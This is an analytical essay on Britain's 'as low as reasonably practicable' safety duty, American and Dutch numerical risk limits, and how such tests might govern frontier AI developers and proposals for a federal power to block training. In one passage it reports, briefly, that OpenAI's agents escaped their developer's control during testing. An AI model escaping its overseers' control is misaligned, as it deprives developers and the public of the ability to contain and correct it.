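In Britain, an employer has a legal duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) before anyone is hurt. This means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the benefit it would bring. Like Learned Hand's formula for negligence, the test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, but it is weighted towards safety, and the employer has to prove that it did enough. The employer also can't pay a higher insurance premium instead of reducing a risk that it could easily reduce.

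### From a coal mine to a general duty

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, died when part of the side of an underground road fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The owner, the state-run National Coal Board, argued that the side had looked firm. It also argued that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost far too much.

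The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The Board only had to support the roads that needed support, and it had not tried to work out which ones did. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must make this comparison before the accident.

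The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied a similar duty to almost every employer, to protect its workers and anyone else its work might endanger. The Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the UK government treats as interchangeable with "as low as reasonably practicable" in its guidance for the nuclear industry. Breaking the duty is a crime even if nobody is injured. Inspectors can order improvements or stop a dangerous activity, and courts can impose unlimited fines.

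Parliament did not state how much risk could remain. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, and that people had too little information to form an opinion. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the industries HSE regulated.

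### The three bands

HSE divides risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever the benefits, so the company must reduce it or stop the activity unless there are exceptional reasons not to. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually press for further reductions. The company must still reduce these risks where reasonably practicable, so it must take a cheap and effective precaution even against a very small risk.

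| Boundary | Yearly risk of death for one person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | The most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| Broadly acceptable level for both | 1 in a million | A very small addition to the ordinary risks of life, about the same as the risk of electrocution at home |

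These figures mostly describe risks that people were already living with. In its nuclear document, HSE noted that only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a risk above 1 in 1,000. It did not calculate the difference between the limits for workers and the public, but wrote that it "seems clear" the public's limit should be at least ten times lower. Few people would object to stricter protection for those who did not choose the risk, but a factor of five or twenty would have been just as easy to defend.

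Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because designers could broadly achieve it. The benchmark therefore depended on what technology allowed as well as on what people would tolerate.

For societal risk, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The gas engineers' limit described earlier gives the same frequency for 50 deaths. HSE's figure came from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Elected politicians thus had a say in this number, but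 they were judging existing plants that would have been expensive to close.

### Legal duty and official guidance

The ALARP duty is law, but the three bands are only policy, as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) points out. The government appointed the taskforce, which the economist John Fingleton led. HSE calls its criteria "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". A factory whose workers face a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 can therefore break the law by leaving out a cheap machine guard. A factory where the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 doesn't automatically commit a crime, although it would find it hard to show that it had done everything reasonable.

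HSE also admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. In most industries, the duty to keep reducing risk matters much more than the limit.

Guidance has more force where a company needs a licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, has its own upper levels based on the same bands. If a plant exceeds one, the operator must show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and have a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR may restrict or close the plant. Two of these levels, the yearly radiation dose limits for workers and the public, are also legal limits.

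Most companies never calculate a risk of death to meet the duty. HSE normally expects them to follow established good practice, which can come from official codes, trade bodies or standards organisations such as ISO and IEC. It assumes that whoever adopted the practice struck a proper balance between cost and risk at the time. This is somewhat circular, because standards committees often leave the level of acceptable risk to the law or the manufacturer. But HSE can decide that existing practice is out of date or inadequate and require more.

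### How much a company must spend

When good practice doesn't settle the matter, a company can compare costs and benefits in money. Suppose 200 people each face a 1-in-20,000 chance per year of dying in an accident. A new safety system would halve that risk for 20 years:

deaths averted = 200 × 20 × (1/20,000 − 1/40,000) = 0.1

The next step is to value a prevented fatality, which means measuring what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not pricing a particular person's life. HSE explains that a value of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would raise £1 million and could expect to prevent one death.

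In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure taken from road safety. *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) gives a road figure of about £1.4 million in 2004 prices, which the rail industry also adopted for an ordinary single death. The Department for Transport updates its values in the UK government's *TAG data book*, and its figure for a fatality was roughly £2 million in the early 2020s. At £2 million per death, preventing 0.1 deaths is worth £200,000.

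The company must then multiply by a disproportion factor, the number of times that costs may exceed benefits before the difference is gross. HSE suggested to the Sizewell B inquiry a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If the 200 people are workers, the most the company must spend is

£200,000 × 3 = £600,000

If they are neighbours of the plant, a risk of 1 in 20,000 is close to the upper limit for the public. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to £2 million to save the same number of lives.

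The £200,000 also includes benefits in later years at full value, although by convention they count for less. In 2001, HSE discounted future benefits by 6% a year but raised the value of safety by 4% a year, because people pay more for it as they grow richer. Together, these rates would reduce the £200,000 to about £165,000 and the workers' ceiling to roughly £500,000.

### Disputes over the test

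Under the 1974 Act, prosecutors must show that a company exposed people to a risk. The company must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is an exception to the usual rule that prosecutors must prove every part of a crime. The Court of Appeal upheld the exception in *R v. Davies* (2002), partly because the employer knows what precautions it considered and why it rejected them. The argument is persuasive for complicated technology, where outsiders may not know which precautions were available.

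No statute sets the disproportion factor, and practice varies. The nuclear industry uses 10 at the upper level and 1 at the lower, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. In 2002, the transport department valued a prevented death at £1.14 million in 2000 prices, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. According to another answer in Hansard, the rail industry used £3.46 million, a factor of about three, when an accident could kill several people or the risk was close to intolerable.

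Judges disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. In the *Baker* case about factory noise, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The taskforce recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon describes this recommendation as an attempt to give effect to Lord Mance's remark. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026.

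A company can also manipulate the calculation through its choice of assumptions, even if its arithmetic is correct. In the example, an operator that expects to close the plant after 5 years instead of 20 reduces its £600,000 ceiling to £150,000. If it also estimates that the new system would cut the risk by a tenth rather than a half, the ceiling falls to £30,000. HSE's rules prevent some of this. A company can't count the cost of a luxury version when a standard one would work, it must subtract savings such as fewer damaged machines, and it can't use a shortage of money as a justification. But these rules mostly cover costs, and an inspector would find it much harder to disprove an optimistic estimate of the risk.

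The opposite complaint is that the duty makes companies spend too much. The taskforce found that ALARP sometimes leads nuclear companies to keep adding safeguards, because they would rather buy another one than argue with an inspector. One reactor design acquired expensive air filters that cut emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, which is hard to defend by any plausible disproportion factor. The taskforce's examples do not prove that most safety spending is wasteful, and the campaign group Stop Sizewell C (2025) told the taskforce that nuclear regulation is already generally proportionate.

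Guidelines can also come to be treated as targets. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses HSE's figures. In the nuclear industry, ONR divided the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million by the estimated chance of fatal cancer, 5% per sievert of radiation, and got a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times that, mostly from natural and medical sources. The taskforce objected that companies and inspectors treated this dose as a target, although ONR had intended it to show inspectors where to stop.

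In July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed that inspectors should not seek further improvements below a dose of 0.1 millisieverts, five times the existing level. By the same calculation, that dose carries a yearly risk of 5 in a million. ONR based the new figure on measurement accuracy, likely doses around nuclear sites and existing radiation law, without any new evidence about what risk the public will accept. It planned to finish its revision by the end of the year, after receiving the findings of a government panel on tolerable risk.

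The European Commission objected more fundamentally, arguing that Britain had unlawfully weakened employers' duty by limiting it to what is reasonably practicable. A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 (Case C-127/05). It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording broke the directive. Britain could therefore keep the test, but the court did not rule on how much risk the test should permit.

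### What ALARP would require of an AI developer

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommends ALARP for high-risk AI as a "third way" between reducing risk as far as possible and as far as technically feasible. European lawmakers chose technical feasibility instead. For frontier models, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests using ALARP in safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

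ALARP would make the most difference to a developer whose model falls just short of a capability threshold. Suppose tests show that the model gives a novice some help towards a biological weapon, but not enough to reach the threshold. Under a typical framework, the developer doesn't have to add the safeguards for the next level. Under ALARP, it would have to consider removing dangerous material from the training data, monitoring accounts more closely, restricting some functions to vetted users, and paying outsiders for longer tests. It would have to adopt each of these unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It would also have to repeat this assessment as better safeguards appeared.

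A regulator would probably start with good practice, which is still developing for frontier AI. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* includes special ALARP guidance for inspectors on unusual work without established practice, and on work that could cause a disaster. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. If one developer already used a safeguard, this would be good evidence that its rivals could too, even if they had less money.

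The framework ratings described earlier suggest that this alone could strengthen developers' commitments considerably, since no company came close to matching the group's best practice on every criterion. But good practice could come to mean whatever developers find convenient, so a public regulator would have to be able to reject it, as HSE can.

The calculation is harder when experts' estimates differ widely. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $1 billion on six more months of tests, which were worth $10 billion by one expert's estimate and $1 million by the other's. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $100 billion according to the first expert, but only up to $10 million according to the second. The disproportion factor makes little difference because the two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

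The burden of proof would matter more. If the evidence favoured neither expert, the developer would have failed to show that the tests were grossly disproportionate, and would have to run them. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victims would lose for lack of evidence. Placing the burden on the developer is an advantage of the British approach when accident records do not exist. However, critics could propose endless precautions against speculative dangers, and the developer would struggle to disprove the need for any of them. A regulator would need to require some evidence that a measure works before the developer had to justify leaving it out.

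*Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the risk appears infinite because the severity does. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. But as with Hand's formula, an infinite loss would justify any precaution, so the developer would never be allowed to stop. ALARP can work here only if somebody puts a finite value on the catastrophe or decides without a calculation which precautions are enough.

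### ALARP without an upper limit

The ALARP duty alone sets no maximum risk. Suppose a developer has adopted every safeguard worth its cost, but its model still has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of killing ten million people. The developer has met the duty and could go ahead, unless someone counts giving up the model as a safeguard.

Regulators sometimes count giving up a hazardous activity as a way to reduce its risk. HSE, for example, lists not storing a flammable substance as one way to control the risk of an explosion. At $10 million per life, the expected loss from the model is $100 billion a year. If the developer must accept costs of up to 10 times that loss to prevent it, it would have to give up the model unless doing so cost more than $1 trillion a year. The result depends on how much the model is worth, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

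HSE's existing limits would not solve the problem. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would just meet the limit on individual risk to the public, even though the expected loss would be about 800,000 lives a year. The societal limit is stricter. If a regulator extended the line through one 50-death accident in 5,000 years, as the gas engineers do, an accident that killed ten million people would be allowed at most once in a billion years. But HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and nobody has evidence that an AI model meets such a limit.

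Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that most projects have limits on the harm they can cause that frontier AI lacks. Even the worst bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, so engineers can estimate the largest loss and plan for it. This is a good reason not to borrow HSE's numbers for AI, but it doesn't rule out every upper limit on acceptable risk. In 1967, Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because workers' exposure was so hard to control. HSE treats such substances as intolerable when no control measure would reliably work, and it doesn't need a probability to decide this.

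Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could forbid a developer to train or release a certain kind of model until the developer demonstrated a reliable way to contain it. Officials would still have to decide what counts as reliable, and should explain their criteria. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". An unwritten limit can stop a dangerous model, but developers can't plan for it and the public can't tell how much risk it allows.

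### Claims of vast benefits

Under current British law, the benefits of an activity help determine whether society tolerates its risks, but have little direct bearing on which precautions a company must take. In its nuclear document, HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. A developer could not normally omit a safeguard by arguing that its model might cure cancer.

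This is changing for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants the proportionality test to include whether a measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". The UK government has promised to let ONR consider economic growth, climate change and national security. The case for this is reasonable, because delaying a reactor may mean burning more gas, which also harms people.

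For AI, the same change could remove most of the duty's force. Suppose the developer in the testing example claims that its model will bring the public $500 billion of benefits a year, and that running the tests would forfeit six months of them. The cost of testing rises from $1 billion to $251 billion, well above the $100 billion ceiling based on the first expert's estimate. The developer no longer has to run the tests, even if that expert is right about the danger.

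The claimed benefits may be as uncertain as the catastrophe, and some would be delayed rather than lost. A regulator that counted them should at least require equally good evidence for both. It would also need an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of benefits, as HSE's top band does in principle. Otherwise, developers could take larger risks by forecasting larger benefits.

### Risk left to rivals

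Some developers' frameworks have allowed weaker safeguards when a rival's model already poses a similar danger. Ziosi and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a judgement of "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, and note that developers choose different baselines.

British regulators would probably not accept a low marginal risk as a defence. HSE expects a company to consider only risks that it can control. In its example, a railway that raises fares doesn't have to consider that some passengers might switch to driving, which is more dangerous, because it can't control or reliably predict their choices. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to reduce the risk from its own model whatever its rivals might do, but would not have to consider whether releasing the model would push those rivals to take more risks.

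This rule stops each company from using the others as an excuse, but following it can increase the total risk. A developer might meet its duty by adding a safeguard that slows its model, and then lose customers to a competitor with no safeguard. In the railway example, HSE thought it proper for the government, rather than the safety regulator, to consider such effects.

The obvious remedy is to put the same duty on every competitor. ARI proposes that the US government hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards. These standards would make it harder for an American developer to win customers by dropping safeguards, though they would not bind companies abroad. American officials might reasonably worry about that, but it is a better reason for an international agreement than for letting domestic companies set their own level of acceptable risk.

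Even if every developer met the duty, their combined risk could be too high. In its nuclear document, HSE recognised that the risk from a whole programme of reactors matters as well as the risk from each one. It concluded that there must be a maximum number of reactors people would tolerate, but that this number was difficult or impossible to specify. If ten developers each had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total yearly chance would be about 1 in 1,000. To limit that total, a government would have to decide how much risk the whole industry may create and how to divide it among companies. The ALARP duty provides no rule for either decision.

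## Numerical limits set by regulators

Some public bodies have set numerical limits on how much risk may remain. American regulators have set them for nuclear reactors and cancer-causing chemicals, and the Dutch government has put one into law to protect people who live near hazardous sites. Most of these figures come from comparing a new risk with risks people already run, an approach the American engineer Chauncey Starr popularized in 1969.

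### Accepted risks and stated preferences

Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society had already found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. If so, one can infer how much risk people tolerate from accident statistics, without asking them. Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity. He compared this risk with a rough money value for the activity's benefit, such as what skiers spend on skiing.

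Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, which he described as the level of "routine living". HSE later chose the same figure as its upper limit for the public.

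The weakness of this argument is that people may live with a risk without having agreed to it. Workers breathed asbestos for decades before they learned what it did to their lungs, and a family beside a refinery may not be able to afford a house elsewhere.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking people about it in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power, and said how much safer or riskier each could acceptably be. The participants considered many existing risks too high, and they did not think the activities they considered riskiest were the most beneficial. They did want society to allow more risk for greater benefits and for voluntary activities, as Starr had claimed it already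 did.

The sample was small and unusual, and respondents gave up nothing by asking for more safety. But the survey is good evidence against inferring from accident statistics that people consent to the risks. Regulators have still relied mostly on statistics, because they provide a number, and have set their limits at a small fraction of the existing risk. This partly answers Fischhoff's objection, because a thousandth of the ordinary accident risk is small even if people think there are far too many accidents.

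### The nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on a numerical goal after the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident recommended one. An NRC history lists early proposals from the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety and from industry, including the Electric Power Research Institute, which Starr had founded. The NRC issued a trial version in 1983 and the final policy statement in 1986.

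Under that statement, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person near the plant, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents (NRC). Americans had about a 5-in-10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the goal works out as

5/10,000 × 0.1% = 5 in 10 million per year

A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million per year. The commissioners wanted nuclear plants to add no significant risk to the lives of people living nearby, and they judged that 0.1% was small enough, though they could have chosen 1% or 0.01% by the same reasoning.

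To check a reactor against these goals directly, engineers would have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on everyone nearby. The NRC therefore mostly uses frequencies of damage to the reactor itself. These are 1 in 10,000 per year for serious damage to the core, and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radiation before people can leave. Suppose such a release would give a nearby resident a 3% chance of prompt death. The resident's yearly risk is then

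1/100,000 × 3% = 3 in 10 million

which is within the goal. The reactor frequencies thus stand in for the risk to people, much as a capability threshold stands in for the risk from an AI model. The difference is that nuclear engineers can calculate how one relates to the other.

An American operator does not break the law merely because its reactor's estimated frequency of core damage is above 1 in 10,000. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes such frequencies as requirements that operators must show they meet, but the NRC's 1986 statement "was not a regulation", as the agency's executive director wrote in a memo to the commissioners (Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The binding standard in the Atomic Energy Act is "adequate protection" of the public, for which Congress gave no number. The NRC normally presumes that a reactor meets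 this standard if it complies with detailed rules on equipment and operation.

The goals mainly influence what the NRC may demand of existing plants, so they restrain the regulator at least as much as the operators. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998). The staff use figures derived from the goals to screen proposed safety improvements. If a reactor is already well within the goals, the staff will find it hard to justify ordering another safeguard.

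Experience also gives some reason to distrust the estimates. Five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This rate is not a fair test of American reactors, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design and a single tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima. But estimates can easily omit an event like that tsunami, even in an industry with detailed failure records for its pumps and valves.

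### Benzene and vinyl chloride

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, a limit it then had to defend in court. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe. It therefore chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve, without estimating how many deaths the change would prevent.

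The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

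Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had avoided the hard choice about how much should be spent on safety, and that the Constitution did not allow it to hand that choice to an agency. The Court has not adopted this view, but his opinion is the clearest judicial argument that elected politicians should set the level of acceptable risk themselves.

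OSHA has since treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as significant, which allows it to regulate. In 1987 it reissued the benzene limit of 1 part per million, this time with estimates that exposure for a whole career would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and about 10 at the new one. The remaining risk was still ten times the level in Stevens's example, but OSHA did not think industry could feasibly go lower. Feasibility often determines how much risk remains, as it did here.

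The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a similar problem with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic that causes liver cancer. The Clean Air Act required the agency to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The EPA based its emission limits on what the best available technology could achieve. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that if no exposure was known to be safe, the EPA had to consider health alone, even if that meant banning emissions.

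In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *NRDC v. EPA* that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Judge Robert Bork wrote that people regard many everyday activities as safe even though they carry some danger. The court required the EPA to decide what level of risk was acceptable without considering cost or feasibility. The agency could consider both afterwards, when it decided how large a margin of safety to add.

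The EPA turned this ruling into two numbers in 1989, when it regulated benzene emissions. It would presume a risk acceptable if the most exposed person, living at the most polluted spot for 70 years, had no more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting cancer from the emissions. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking account of cost and feasibility. The agency had compared these figures with everyday risks, but described the choice as a judgement. Congress endorsed the approach in 1990 and required a further review if the risk to the most exposed person was above 1 in a million.

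A factory owner never has to prove that its emissions meet either number. The EPA, a public body, makes the difficult estimate of risk for a whole industry and writes rules about filters, leaks and monitoring. An inspector can check whether a company follows these rules, and a company that breaks them faces fines.

### The Dutch limit near hazardous sites

Dutch law comes closest to making a level of risk binding in itself. In the 1980s the government reasoned that a hazardous site should add no more than 1% to the risk of death for the people least likely to die anyway. These were children aged about 10 to 14, whose yearly risk was around 1 in 10,000:

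1/10,000 × 1% = 1 in a million per year

The Dutch government made a risk limit of 1 in a million a year statutory in 2004, after an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede killed 23 people in 2000. The limit applies to the risk of being killed for an imaginary person who stands unprotected in one place all year. Authorities may not permit a new chemical plant if homes, schools or hospitals would fall inside the area where the risk exceeds the limit, and they may not allow new homes there either. Where existing homes were too close, companies had to reduce the risk, or the sites or the residents had to move.

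A limit like this works only if everybody calculates risk the same way. Two competent engineers can reach very different answers for the same storage tank if they assume different failure rates. The Dutch government therefore prescribes the software, the failure rates and many other assumptions. This prevents a company from meeting the limit by hiring a consultant who uses more optimistic assumptions, but the accuracy of the result still depends on the accuracy of the official ones.

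The Dutch were more cautious about societal risk. Their guideline for accidents that kill at least N people was a frequency of 10⁻³/N² per year. For a thousand deaths, this allows one accident in a billion years, which is 10,000 times stricter than the British gas engineers' maximum. But a local authority could exceed the guideline if it explained why. This matters for AI because the main concern about frontier models is a catastrophe that kills many people at once, the kind of risk for which the Dutch set no binding limit.

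The American and Dutch figures are easier to compare when they all refer to one year. (The EPA's figures are for getting cancer, the others for death.)

| Source of the figure | Original form | Yearly equivalent | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years | 1 in 45,000 | Shows that a risk is significant enough to regulate |
| EPA, upper figure | 1 in 10,000 over 70 years | 1 in 700,000 | Presumption that guides binding emission rules |
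| Dutch law | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million | Binding limit for homes, schools and hospitals |
| NRC, prompt death | 0.1% of ordinary accident risk | 1 in 2 million | Policy goal |
| EPA, lower figure | 1 in a million over 70 years | 1 in 70 million | Aim, subject to cost and feasibility |

### Bodies that could set a limit for AI

The European Commission has the strongest existing powers over frontier models. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents and test models. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the Commission issue common rules if it finds the industry's Code of Practice inadequate. It could try to use this power to replace each company's own risk acceptance criteria with a public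 limit. A provider might argue in court that the Act requires it only to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to meet a fixed limit.

American and British testing institutes have expertise but little authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, began by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain created its AI Security Institute without statutory power to license or ban a model. Either institute could publish a recommended level of acceptable risk, but developers could ignore it, though courts or insurers might take notice.

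Existing American regulators can act only within their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration can reject a medical device that contains AI, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep AI out of a reactor's control room, but neither oversees the training of a general-purpose model. An agency that used an old statute to regulate that training would probably lose in court, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. A binding American limit on frontier AI would therefore almost certainly need a new federal law.

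Behrens and Özcan argue that governments should set the level of acceptable risk, because they already do so for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where companies have to prove that they meet the standard. AI companies choose the level themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice. Khlaaf and Myers West reach the same conclusion from Starr's later writing. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and elected or accountable decision-makers should judge whether to accept it.

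Industry bodies helped to shape the nuclear safety goals, which five appointed commissioners adopted. The goals do not bind operators. Medical device manufacturers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971. But regulators in these fields can overrule a company before anyone is harmed, and they have to give public reasons that people can challenge. This may matter more than whether they have a numerical limit.

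### Amodei's proposal for a power to block training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving the US government such a power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments by developers, testing by government or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside each company, a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control over the industry's pace of progress. He thinks the risks can never be zero but the right choices can make them "very small". He opposes a general pause.

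Under the testing element of Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposal, officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model presented what he called "an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei argued that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single careless company can endanger the public. He also wants states to be free to adopt stricter rules in most areas (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

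This goes further than Anthropic's position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, but not training. Authority over training matters because a model can do harm before its release. Somebody could steal it, or it could escape its developer's control during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI's proposal is weaker than either version. Its outside evaluator could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

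### What counts as an unacceptable risk

The phrase "unacceptable risk to the public" gives no rule for deciding which risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's more detailed June framework would let an agency act when a model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with its safeguards in place (Anthropic, 2026). It cites California's SB 53 for the meaning of catastrophic risk, which refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework gives no probability at which such a risk becomes significant.

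After the benzene case, OSHA had to decide what counted as a "significant" risk, and an AI agency applying the same word would be in a worse position. OSHA could study leukaemia among workers who had breathed benzene for decades, while an AI agency might have test results, a few incidents and experts who disagree widely. If the law made the agency prove that the risk was significant, a developer could argue that the agency hadn't, and might well win. Congress could avoid this by forbidding the most dangerous kinds of training until the developer shows that they are safe enough. The lack of evidence would then count against the developer, as it does under the British duty to reduce risk.

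Who makes the finding matters just as much. To prevent overreach, the June framework suggests several optional restrictions on the agency. One would bar the agency from acting on "its own assessment of risk" and let it act only if required reports were missing, the outside evaluation was inadequate, or the developer's assessment or the outside evaluator had found a significant risk. If the evaluator estimated a 1-in-5,000 chance of catastrophe per year and considered this insignificant, officials who thought 1 in 100,000 was already too high could not stop the model. The evaluator would have set the acceptable level of risk, although the government held the power to enforce it.

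Safety advocates made a related complaint about a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Copying a number from another field would not settle the matter. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million of the 340 million people in the United States. An average American would then have a 1-in-34 chance of being among the dead. Under the NRC's goal for prompt deaths, the permitted frequency would be

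34 × 5/10,000,000 = about 1 in 59,000 per year

The Dutch guideline for societal risk would allow an event that kills 10 million people at most 10⁻³ ÷ (10⁷)² times a year, or once in 100 million billion years. This differs from the result under the NRC's goal by a factor of more than a trillion. The NRC's goal gives no extra weight to many people dying at once, while the Dutch formula, which was meant for accidents at chemical plants, gives a great deal. Before any formula could help, a legislature would have to decide how much worse it considers many deaths in one catastrophe than the same number of separate deaths.

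Some critics would rather limit what developers do than judge how dangerous each model is. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. In Westover's view, decisions would therefore depend on unprincipled judgements made under strong commercial pressure, and dangerous models would receive official approval. Westover prefers rules such as a cap on the computing power spent on AI research, or a ban on using any model for that research until it is six months old.

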